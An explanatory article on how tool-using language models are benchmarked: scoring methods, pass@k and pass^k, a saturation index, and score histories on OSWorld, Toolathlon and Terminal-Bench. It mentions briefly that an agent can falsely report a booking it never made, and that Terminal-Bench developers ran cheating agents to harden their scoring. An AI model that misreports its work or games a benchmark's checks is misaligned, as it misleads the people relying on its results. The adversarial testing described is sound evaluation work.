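# Benchmark saturation and task coverage in evaluations of tool-using language models

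## How are tool-using language models tested?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Benchmarks for tool-using language models measure whether a model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, can use other software to do things such as find an order in a database, change a flight, edit a file, or run a program. Even a carefully built benchmark can stop being informative. The best models may all score near the top, so it no longer separates them (saturation), or its tasks may cover only a small part of the work people want done (coverage).

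### Tool calls, agents and harnesses

A language model on its own produces text, and its knowledge is limited to its training data. It therefore has trouble with current information, exact calculation and reliable interaction with outside systems (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*). With tools, it can look up current facts through a search engine, do arithmetic with a code interpreter, and change records through a database connection.

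To use one of these programs, the model writes a *tool call*, a structured request that names the program and gives the values to run it with, such as `get_user_details(user_id="mia_li_3668")`. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the program and puts the result into the model's next input. An *agent* is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it finishes or hits a limit. The *harness*, which some developers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's score always reflects both the model and the harness, because the two can only be tested together.

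The *environment* is whatever the tools act on, such as a table of reservations, a file system, a website or a simulated phone. Its *state* is its contents at a given moment. The *trajectory* is the complete record of one attempt, including every message, tool call and result. Anthropic distinguishes the trajectory from the *outcome*, which is the state of the environment when the attempt ends. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

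*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) breaks a task into four parts: a user's request, a starting state, a set of available tools and an expected outcome.

### One airline booking from start to finish

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) simulated an airline with 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. They worked at Sierra, which makes customer-service agents. The agent under test has thirteen tools. Six change the database, for example by booking or cancelling a trip, and the other seven look up information, do calculations or transfer the customer to a human.

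A second language model plays the customer, following a written instruction that the agent never sees. In one task the customer is Mia Li, who wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on May 20, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop, and she wants the cheapest option. She has three bags, wants no insurance and hopes to pay with two travel certificates. If the airline accepts only one, she'd rather use the larger and put the rest on her card ending in 7447. The simulated customer is also instructed not to volunteer information, so the agent has to ask for these details.

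The agent gets a different document, the airline's policy. Under this policy, a reservation can use at most one travel certificate, and the number of free bags depends on the customer's membership tier and cabin. Before changing the database, the agent must list the details and get an explicit yes. The booking software enforces some of the rules by returning an error, but it does not check the baggage allowance, so the agent has to work that out from the policy.

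In the run that Yao and colleagues print, the agent, OpenAI's GPT-4o, completes the task in four tool calls. The first fetches Mia's profile, which shows a gold membership and certificates worth $100 and $250. The second searches for direct flights and finds two, leaving at 1 and 6 a.m. The simulated customer mentions that she can't leave before 11 a.m. only when the agent offers these flights. The third call searches for routes with one stop and returns four, all through Atlanta. The cheapest costs $204 but leaves at 7 a.m. Two leave in the evening, at $255 and $261, and the customer chooses the $255 one. She then asks to use both certificates. The agent declines, citing the policy, and proposes paying $250 with the larger certificate and $5 with the card. She agrees, and the agent makes the fourth call, `book_reservation`, the only one that writes data.

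The database now holds one new reservation, with two flights, one passenger, three free bags, no insurance and two payments. The simulator sends a stop signal, and scoring begins. The task includes the one correct booking, written in advance. In a *final-state check*, a program compares the final database with the one that the correct booking would produce, and the agent passes only if the two are identical. The steps leading to the booking don't affect the result, so the agent could have searched for one-stop flights first or asked its questions in another order and still passed. It would have failed if it had booked the $261 route or charged Mia for a bag, even if the conversation had gone smoothly.

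Some tasks add a second condition, that the agent's replies contain certain facts. In a retail task about returning a water bottle, the agent must mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64 to the customer. Each condition is scored 0 or 1 and the two scores are multiplied, so there is no partial credit.

This check works only if exactly one outcome is right, which is why Mia's instruction is so specific about cards and certificates. Yao and colleagues drafted each instruction, ran an agent on it, read the trajectory and reworded the draft until they saw no ambiguity left. The check can still miss errors, such as an agent making the correct booking without waiting for the user's confirmation. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese counterpart, reports that some invalid tasks remain in the English original.

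Later versions have kept this design and extended it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives tools to the simulated customer as well as the agent. In its phone-support tasks, the agent may have to talk the customer through switching off airplane mode, and the benchmark checks whether the phone ends up with a connection. In March 2026 Sierra released the current version, *τ³-Bench*, which corrects many of the older tasks and adds voice calls and a simulated bank with 698 internal documents.

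### Other ways to score a task

A single tool call can be tested more simply, by comparing it with a reference call. In *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) parse each call and compare its structure with the reference. In a typical item from Inspect Evals' *BFCL*, a UK government adaptation of the test, a user describes a die that lands on six 60 percent of the time and asks for the probability of exactly five sixes in twenty rolls. The model has one function available, `calc_binomial_probability`, and the reference is a call to it with n=20, k=5 and p=0.6. The model has to extract these three numbers from a conversational request and assign them to the right parameters, but it doesn't need to work out the probability itself. Scoring by a fixed rule also costs little to run and gives the same verdict every time, which *Notation Matters* (2026)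 describes as its advantage over using a model as judge.

The method works poorly for longer tasks. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes a hotel guest who wants a quiet room. Suppose the test requires the agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the support ticket, in that order. An agent that looked at the ticket first, or skipped an unnecessary look at the profile, would fail even if it did the job correctly. Microsoft therefore checks that the final records show the request in the booking and the ticket closed with the right resolution. However, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, note that a single verdict on the end state ignores how efficient the agent was and how it treated the user.

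Evaluations of software tasks can use unit tests, small programs that check whether code behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problem reports from popular Python projects. The agent edits the code, and the scoring program then runs the project's tests. According to Anthropic, a solution succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking the ones that worked before.

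Many answers change nothing in a database and have no unit test, so benchmarks often use another language model to judge them. In *MCP-AgentBench*, Guo, Xu and colleagues give OpenAI's o3-mini the user's question, a reference answer and the agent's answer, and it returns pass or fail. Such a judge can handle different wordings of the same answer, but its verdicts can vary between runs, and someone has to compare them with human judgments before trusting them. Mixed designs limit what the judge decides. In the quiet-room task, code checks the records, and the judge decides only whether the agent mentioned that the room is subject to availability.

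Human graders remain the standard for checking the other methods, but they are slow. Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 attempts from four tool-calling benchmarks, which took 89 hours, or nearly eleven minutes per attempt. The experts rejected the official verdict in 92 cases.

### Success rate, pass@k and pass^k

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Evaluators therefore often run each task several times. The *success rate* is the share of attempts that pass, averaged over the tasks. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k*, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k succeed. When k is 1, both equal the success rate.

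Take one task and five attempts, of which three succeed. The success rate is 60 percent. Now let k be 2. There are ten ways to pick two attempts out of the five. Three of those pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 30 percent. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 90 percent. In general, with n attempts and c successes, and with C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the estimates for a task are:

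pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

A benchmark's pass@3 and pass^3 are calculated for each task and then averaged over all tasks, because neither can be derived from the overall success rate. If an agent always passes half the tasks and never passes the rest, its success rate, pass@3 and pass^3 are all 50 percent. An agent that passes every task half the time also has a success rate of 50 percent, but its pass@3 is 87.5 percent and its pass^3 is 12.5 percent.

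Pass@k comes from code generation, where a programmer can discard failed attempts if tests identify one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work like customer service, where a company needs the same correct result every time.

The gap between passing a task once and passing it every time can be very wide. Microsoft ran twelve models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks. The best model, OpenAI's since superseded GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65.36 percent of runs. It passed 462 tasks at least once (a pass@20 of 91.12 percent) and 128 tasks every time (a pass^20 of 25.25 percent). If it had the same 65 percent chance of success on every task, it would pass all twenty runs on only about one task in 5,000, so its successes must have been heavily concentrated on some tasks.

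Two weaker models in the same test had almost equal success rates, 37.91 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.66 percent for Kimi-K2.6. Kimi solved more tasks at least once in twenty attempts (84.22 percent against 70.02 percent), while Opus solved more tasks in all twenty attempts (13.81 percent against 3.16 percent). Opus is therefore the better choice unless someone can check the result and try again.

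### The main families of benchmark

Single-function tests such as BFCL measure whether a model picks the right function and fills in the right values. They include requests that no available function can satisfy, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *BFCL* page notes. Conversational tests, above all the τ-bench series, add a simulated user and a set of rules. MCP tests use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools, which are offered by programs called servers. Guo and colleagues, for example, assembled 600 queries over 188 tools on 33 servers. Web and desktop tests, such as WebArena and OSWorld, give the agent a browser or a whole operating system, and scripts inspect the pages, files, settings and databases it leaves behind. Coding and terminal tests include SWE-bench Verified, in which the model repairs code, and Terminal-Bench, in which it does command-line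 jobs such as building the Linux kernel from source code.

The types of test overlap. BFCL has added multi-turn conversations, and Microsoft's business tasks combine a simulated user with tools provided over MCP. Hu and colleagues describe a general shift in the field from checking that a call is well formed towards checking that the whole task was completed.

### Who relies on the scores

Developers use the scores to see whether a change has helped or broken something, and to choose models. According to Anthropic, a team with good tests can evaluate a new model and switch to it in days, while a team without them needs weeks of testing. Buyers also have to choose models, but are usually less able to test them themselves. Sierra, which made τ-bench and so has an interest in promoting it, calls it the "de facto standard" for researchers, model builders and enterprises. Vaghasiya and colleagues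 criticize such scores but agree that they guide decisions about deployment.

Safety evaluators need to know what a model can do with tools, but a model that garbles its tool calls may fail a hard test without revealing much about its other abilities. For this reason, Inspect Evals adapted BFCL as a check to run before more complex tasks. Scores on such a benchmark stop being useful for comparing the best models once those models reach the ceiling.

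## When is a benchmark saturated?

Some researchers call a benchmark saturated when models match human scores on it, some when models score close to 100 percent, and some when it no longer separates the best models. A benchmark can be saturated by one of these definitions but not by another.

### Three definitions

The human standard is easy to explain, but human scores are often missing, and teams have measured them in different ways. A benchmark may also still distinguish between models that have all passed the human score. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) reject the human standard for both reasons in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*.

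ALE-Bench is a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn higher scores. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) found that nearly half of all runs beat the median human contestant, yet the contest scores still split the ten best models into three statistically distinct tiers. They then regraded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 problems, and the top ten fell into a single tier because pass-or-fail grading ignores how far a score is above or below the pass mark.

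Scores near 100 percent are a better sign of saturation. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) treats MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, as close to saturated because several leading models score above 90 percent. Developers of newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, no longer report MMLU scores. That alone doesn't prove saturation, since a developer may omit a score for cost or marketing reasons.

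A test can still separate models when their scores are high. On a test of 10,000 questions, scores of 99 and 97 percent are easy to tell apart. The lower-scoring model makes three times as many errors, and the gap is about ten times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). A test can also stop separating models at a lower score, such as 80 percent.

Akhtar and colleagues therefore start from the third definition and add a requirement. A benchmark is *saturated* when it no longer separates the best models and their scores are near its *ceiling*, the highest score a model can reach in practice. Faulty tasks can keep the ceiling below 100 percent. If the benchmark no longer separates the best models but their scores are well below the ceiling, this is called *stagnation*.

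Stagnation can end, because the models may share a weakness that a new training method later removes, or the scoring may be too noisy to reveal differences that already exist. In slides presenting the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as a case where models clustered until a technical advance separated them again.

The public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified looks more like stagnation than saturation. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, analysed it as it stood in July 2026. Its entries dated from 2023 to 2025, so the newest models are absent. The two leading entries each solve 396 of the 500 tasks, or 79.2 percent. Among the top thirty, no entry differs from its neighbour by more than chance could explain. But the top ten together solve 449 tasks, so other systems in the group solve about half of the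 tasks that each leader fails.

### The saturation index, step by step

Akhtar and colleagues also propose a *saturation index*, a number between 0 and 1 that anyone can calculate from a leaderboard using only the number of tasks, the best score and the fifth-best score.

The first step is to estimate how far a score could be off by chance. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of the tasks that its makers could have written, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different score. For a model that passes a share s of n tasks, the usual standard error is the square root of s(1 − s)/n. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating such errors for language model tests, most of which had appeared without them. Akhtar and colleagues change the formula by replacing n with a smaller "effective" number of tasks, n^α:

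SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α )

The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 and is set to 0.5, which is the same as taking the square root of n, so a test with 500 tasks counts as if it had about 22. This adjustment is used because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. With the true n, the largest tests would have tiny errors and would almost never count as saturated.

The second step is the error of the gap between the best model, with score s₁, and the fifth, with score s₅. Assuming that the two errors are independent, their squares add up:

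SE(gap) = √( (s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / n^α )

Next, they divide the gap by its error:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

If R is small, the gap is no bigger than chance would produce. The last step turns R into the index:

S = exp(−R²)

When the first and fifth models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. The index falls to 0.37 when the gap equals its error and to 0.02 when the gap is twice its error. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

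Suppose the best model on a benchmark scores 0.94 and the fifth scores 0.86. Their per-task variances, 0.94 × 0.06 and 0.86 × 0.14, sum to 0.1768. With 50 tasks and α = 0.5, the effective number of tasks is √50 = 7.07. The standard error of the gap is √(0.1768/7.07) = 0.158, so R is 0.08/0.158 = 0.51 and the index is exp(−R²) = 0.77. The table repeats the calculation for a test ten times as large and for α = 1, which restores the usual formula.

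| Tasks | α | Effective tasks | Error of the gap | R | Index | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5 | 7.1 | 15.8 points | 0.51 | 0.77 | high |
| 500 | 0.5 | 22.4 | 8.9 points | 0.90 | 0.45 | moderate |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 5.9 points | 1.35 | 0.16 | low |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 1.9 points | 4.25 | almost 0 | very low |

The scores are the same in every row. An agent benchmark can therefore have a high index just because it has few tasks, even though its leader is eight points ahead of the fifth model. The choice of α matters just as much. The value 0.5 is a compromise between ignoring the size of a test and letting size dominate, and is not derived from any statistical theory.

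Akhtar and colleagues tested how much their results depend on α. When they changed it from 0.5 to 1, the order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 (18.3 percent) stayed in the same band. They note that most moved only to a neighbouring band, but some move further. MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems on which the top five models score between 98.2 and 99.2 percent, has an index of 0.92 in the study. With α = 1 its index would be 0.14, which would move it from the very high band to the low one.

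The names of the bands can also mislead. By the usual 95 percent standard, a gap counts as real if it is at least 1.96 times its error, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. In the third row of the table, the gap is only 1.35 times its error, so the test hasn't reliably separated the first model from the fifth, even though the index is as low as 0.16. The index is better for comparing benchmarks with one another than for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

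### What a small test can resolve

Many agent benchmarks are about as small as the one in the example. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts 50 tasks in τ-bench's airline set and 45 in CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers. The version of AssistantBench it analysed, a set of web tasks, has 33. Such tasks take a lot of work to make. According to Dong and colleagues, OSWorld's developers reported spending twice as much effort on each task's scoring script as on the task itself.

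On a test with 50 tasks, each task is worth two percentage points, so scores of 94 and 86 percent mean that one model passed 47 tasks and the other 43. In the most favourable case for the leader, it passed every task the other did and four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good, there would be a one in eight chance that all four tasks favoured the same model. The leader would need six such tasks, or a lead of 12 points, to meet the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

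Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Position* that the ordinary error formula understates the error for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the extreme case where a model passes all 50 tasks in a test, the formula gives an error of zero, as if the model could never fail a task of that kind.

Larger tests can detect smaller differences between models, but leading models can still score too close together to tell apart. Dong and colleagues calculated that SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, can usually detect a difference of about 6.3 points. The largest gap between consecutive scores in its top ten was 1.4 points.

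Tasks that all the leading systems pass, or all fail, also cannot distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues counted 285 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all of the top ten systems solve and 51 that none of them solves, which leaves 164 that distinguish among the ten. The top two have different results on only 36 tasks, and each solves 18 that the other fails. Across all 134 entries, however, 94 percent of the tasks are solved by some systems and failed by others. SWE-bench Verified can still distinguish a weak coding agent from a strong one, so whether a benchmark can separate models depends on which models are being compared.

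Liu and colleagues stress that failing to detect a difference between two systems doesn't prove they are equal. To show equality, a tester would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger. Liu and colleagues also ran their test on the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, and could separate 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs of systems. The set's size helped, but so did the much wider range of scores on that leaderboard, from 0.2 to 52.6 percent.

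An agent can get different results on the same tasks, which adds to the error from task sampling. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, using three models and two harnesses. The score for the same model and harness varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. An announced improvement of two or three points may therefore be luck. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis from this experiment found that detecting a two-point gain takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point gain about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the amount of data.

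More tasks may not help much when the harness is the main source of uncertainty. In Liu and colleagues' data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, solves between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks across nine harnesses. That range of 29.8 percentage points is more than three times the spread across the top thirty.

Hardy and colleagues estimated how much this matters across 22 agent benchmarks, using a reliability measure that runs from 0 (the ranking is all noise) to 1 (the ranking would stay the same under new conditions). Reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99 for complete systems, each a particular model in a particular harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the underlying models. Even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by less than 0.10, because the models had run in too few harnesses. A leaderboard may therefore help a buyer choose a finished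 product even if it is poor evidence of which model is better.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. The reports used 190 benchmarks. The team mostly kept text-based ones that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to fill gaps, such as tests in more languages. Of the final 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

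A larger α lowers every benchmark's index, so the count of 29 would have been smaller under the usual error formula. Most of those 29 tests also don't involve tools. Only four of the 60 benchmarks clearly test tool use: SWE-bench, τ-bench, Terminal-Bench and Terminal-Bench 2.0, and the last two are versions of the same test. The list doesn't include BFCL or any MCP benchmark, and its restriction to text excluded desktop tests like OSWorld, in which agents work from screenshots. Most of the others test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, language or code writing. The study is good evidence that saturation is common, but it doesn't establish a rate for tool-use benchmarks.

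Older benchmarks were somewhat more likely to be saturated. Of those released within the previous two years, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. On its own, this trend could be due to chance, but in a regression that included other properties, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that scores gradually converge because developers repeatedly tune their models against the same tests, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause.

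Larger tests had lower saturation, partly because the formula includes the number of items. In the worked example, going from 50 tasks to 500 cut the index from 0.77 to 0.45 without any change in the scores. The finding is still useful because more items make smaller differences visible, but it isn't independent evidence that models take longer to master large tests.

Several supposed safeguards against saturation made no clear difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written tests were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, though age may still explain some of the difference.

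Surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions are kept secret so that models can't learn the answers in training. They concluded that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private (eight in the conference version of the paper). If private benchmarks saturated half as often as public ones, about one of the four would be saturated instead of two, and a sample this small can't detect that difference. Whether secrecy slows saturation therefore remains an open question. Secrecy could also make scores more trustworthy without stopping them from converging, because models can learn to do well on a hidden benchmark without having seen its answers.

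### What the index leaves out

The index measures only the first of the two conditions in the definition of saturation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, which assumes that the best model has already reached it. The formula therefore doesn't measure how much room remains above that score.

This can produce odd results. If the scores in the 50-task example were 54 and 46 percent instead of 94 and 86 percent, the gap would still be eight points, but chance errors are larger in the middle of the scale, so the index would rise from 0.77 to 0.91. The benchmark would count as more saturated even though the best model would fail almost half the tasks instead of 6 percent.

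In the study, LiveBench, a general test whose makers regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99, higher than MATH-500's, although its top scores are only around 79 percent. Akhtar and colleagues describe this as stagnation rather than completion of the task, and they admit that the two are hard to tell apart because good estimates of a benchmark's ceiling are rare.

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, found a similar pattern when applying the index to different kinds of task. The highly saturated mathematics benchmarks all had nearly perfect top scores. Almost all of the writing benchmarks were highly saturated too, but most of their top scores were well below the maximum. Majumdar's explanation is that good writing depends partly on the reader's taste, which the model can't know, so no model could get a perfect score. If so, these benchmarks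 may be at their ceilings, though a future model that pulls ahead would show that they were only stagnant. The index would be the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a check of the failed tasks.

The index also treats the scores of two models as independent, although both models attempt the same tasks. Dong and colleagues use a version that compares the models task by task. For the models that pass 47 and 43 of 50 tasks, it gives about 0.54 if the stronger model passes every task the weaker one passes, and about 0.79 if the two models never fail the same task. Results on SWE-benchVerified are closer to the first case, since the stronger of two leading systems typically solves about 93 percent of the tasks that the weaker one solves. A task-by-task comparison therefore makes better use of a small test, but it requires the result for every task, and many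 developers publish only a total.

### When saturation is good news

If a benchmark is a sound test of a clearly defined skill, and the best models all score near the highest achievable score, they have probably mastered the skill. Their scores no longer separate them because they differ little in that skill. A buyer who needs only that skill can choose among them on price or speed.

Some evidence suggests that high scores reflect dependable ability. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) found that models that do well on a task also tend to give consistent answers when someone rewords the input without changing its meaning. The paper suggests that some older tasks, which researchers abandoned as too easy, may now be suitable for uses that demand reliability.

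The score at which a benchmark counts as saturated depends on what the agent will be used for. An agent with a 95 percent chance of success on every task has only a 66 percent chance of completing a given task in all of eight attempts (pass^8), which is too low for issuing refunds unsupervised.

The benchmark must also measure the skill its name suggests. Models can converge on a high score because they have all learned the quirks of a flawed test. Akhtar and Reuel call saturation on a benchmark with known flaws the worst case, because people may conclude that the models have a skill the test never properly measured.

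## How quickly have tool-use benchmarks been used up?

When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, the best agent its makers tested completed 12.24 percent of its desktop tasks, while people completed 72.36 percent. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed 85.4 percent of a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. By July, Anthropic was reporting results on a harder replacement. Other tool-use benchmarks have also become saturated, some in less than a year.

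### The record

Most of the recent scores in the table come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on July 24, or from R&D World (2026), which compiled figures from Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents in June. The release scores are the ones the makers published, except for the 59.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which Claude Opus 4.5 scored later in the month of release. GAIA, one of the older tests, consists of questions that require searching the web and reading files.

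| Benchmark | Released | Tasks | Best score at release | Latest best score found | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | July 2023 | 812 | 14.4% | not reported for Claude Opus 5 | — |
| GAIA | November 2023 | 466 | 15% | not reported for Claude Opus 5 | GAIA2 (2025) |
| BFCL | February 2024 | varies by version | varies by version | not reported for Claude Opus 5 | later versions under the same name |
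| OSWorld | April 2024 | 369 | 12.2% | 85.4% (April 2026, corrected tasks) | OSWorld 2.0 (June 2026) |
| τ-bench | June 2024 | 165 | under 50% | not reported for Claude Opus 5 | τ²-Bench (2025), τ³-Bench (March 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 500 | 33.2% | 96.0% (July 2026) | SWE-bench Pro (2025) |
| MCP-Atlas | 2025 | 1,000 | — | 85.8% (July 2026) | — |
| Toolathlon | October 2025 | 108 | 38.6% | 80.6% (July 2026, corrected tasks) | Toolathlon-Verified (June 2026) |
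| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 59.3% | 88.0% (June 2026, version 2.1) | Terminal-Bench 3.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | mid-2026 | 74 | 34.4% | 43.3% (July 2026) | further releases planned |

The best models of late 2026 would probably score a little higher than these figures. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes improvements in coding, reasoning and vision over the models that set several of these scores.

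Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose unevenly. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9 percent in November 2025, which *Claude Opus 4.5*, a post on the blog thezvi, described as a new high. The next model in the line, Opus 4.6, scored 80.8 percent. This stagnation lasted only a few months, though that winter it could reasonably have been taken for a ceiling near 80 percent. According to AllThings.How, Opus 4.7 then scored 87.6 percent. Mythos Preview scored 93.9 percent in April, Mythos 5 reached 95.5 percent in June, and Opus 5 reached 96.0 percent in July. The last gain amounts to two or three tasks out of 500.

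Scores on OSWorld-Verified leveled off at a lower point. Mythos 5 scored 85.0 percent, compared with 85.4 for Mythos Preview, which was released two months earlier, although Mythos 5 did better on SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.8 scored 83.4 percent. On OSWorld 2.0, Opus 4.8 scored 55.7 percent and Opus 5 scored 70.6, so the replacement again shows some difference between models. However, it started with much less room for improvement than the original did.

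### Toolathlon from 38.6 to 80.6 percent

Toolathlon is a good case to follow closely because its makers published repeated-run results from the start. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *The Tool Decathlon* in October 2025, with 108 tasks, 32 applications and 604 tools. They thought earlier tests were too narrow because many covered only one application or spelled out the steps in the prompt.

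A Toolathlon task usually involves several applications. In one, the agent downloads Python homework submissions from an email inbox, runs each file, and enters a grade of 10 or 0 in Canvas, a course-management system. If a student submitted more than once, only the latest submission counts. In another, the agent finds overdue customer tickets in a company database, looks up the procedure in a PDF manual, and emails the managers and customers concerned.

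The instructions are vague in the way real requests are. One asks the agent to update a table of job candidates from a set of résumés, with special treatment for anyone who applied for a closed position. It doesn't specify the format or say where open positions are listed, so the agent has to copy the style of the existing entries and find the list itself. Li and colleagues wrote the tasks so that the environment always makes clear what the user wants, so each has one correct outcome that a program can check.

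The test environments took a lot of work to build. For 72 of the 108 tasks, a script or a set of files prepares the starting state, such as a course with dozens of students. Every team running the test would have needed hundreds of Google accounts to create a realistic Gmail inbox, so Li and colleagues ran an open-source mail server instead. They also ran open-source software for the online shop and the course system. Other tasks use live services, including Google Sheets and Notion. Each task has its own scoring script. When the right answer changes over time, as with a question about Nvidia's current shareholders, the script looks it up during scoring.

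For each task, the agent gets between 28 and 128 tools, about 70 on average, many of which it doesn't need. The agent can take up to 100 turns, though the best model in the paper used about 20. Building a task took a computer science graduate student four to six hours, and each round of checking took about five more, which helps explain why the benchmark has only 108 tasks.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first in October 2025 with 38.6 percent. GPT-5 followed with 30.6 percent, and the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, reached 20.1 percent. Giving GPT-5 more reasoning effort did not improve its score (29.0 percent). The number of turns a task took explained only part of its difficulty. Li and colleagues split the tasks into three equal groups by average number of turns. Success rates were generally lower in the groups with more turns, but Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both did better on the longest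 group than on the middle one. Li and colleagues suggest this is because models often stopped before they had looked at enough of the available information. Very long tool outputs, such as a whole web page's source code, appeared in roughly 15 to 35 percent of attempts, depending on the model, and most models did worse on those attempts.

| Model | Date | Task set | Success rate | Pass@3 | Pass^3 |
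|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | original | 38.6% | 51.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | original | 48.8% | 62.0% | 34.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | original | 54.6% | — | — |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | Verified | 79.9% | 88.0% | 71.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | Verified | 80.6% | 87.0% | 73.1% |

The March figures come from Toolathlon's own leaderboard, *The Tool Decathlon*. By June, the aggregator LLM Stats listed Gemini 3.5 Flash at 56.5 percent, and developers had reported all 20 results there themselves. That same month, the benchmark's makers released Toolathlon-Verified, for which people had reviewed the prompts, reference answers and scoring scripts. Anthropic used this version in July.

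The jump from the fifties to about 80 percent therefore reflects both better models and better tasks. If a faulty script had been rejecting correct work, repairing it would raise every model's score. Running one of the older models on both versions would show how much of the jump comes from the repairs, but none of the models in the table has a score on both.

Comparing repeated runs partly avoids this problem. In October, Sonnet 4.5 solved 56 tasks at least once in three attempts but only 22 of them (39 percent) every time. The same ratio was 37 of 67 (55 percent) for Gemini 3.1 Pro in March and 79 of 94 (84 percent) for Opus 5 in July. A task that no agent can pass is not counted in either number, so repairs should affect this ratio less than they affect the success rate. Agents have apparently become much more consistent on the tasks they can do at all.

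Nine months after the first results, Toolathlon no longer separates Anthropic's best models. Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 (79.3 percent) are within 1.3 points of one another, which is less than two tasks. Opus 5 failed 14 tasks on all three attempts. A few of these failures may come from remaining defects that Anthropic found in the scoring scripts, including a reference answer that points to a renamed code repository. Whether the benchmark is saturated or progress has only paused depends on how many of the 14 tasks are solvable.

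### Three generations of Terminal-Bench

The first Terminal-Bench came out in spring 2025 and version 2.0 that November. Within weeks, Opus 4.5 scored 59.3 percent on version 2.0. By June 2026, Mythos 5 had scored 88.0 percent on the revised version 2.1, Fable 5 had scored 84.3 percent and GPT-5.5 had scored 83.4 percent.

According to the Terminal-Bench site, the team built version 3.0 partly because many of the older tasks had become saturated and leaderboard scores had converged into a narrow band that might not reflect real differences between models. More than 100 people contributed or reviewed tasks for the new version. Agents still work from a command line, but the tasks now involve chip designs, formal proofs, mechanical parts and musical scores as well as code. During development, the team also ran agents that tried to cheat, to check that the scoring could withstand this.

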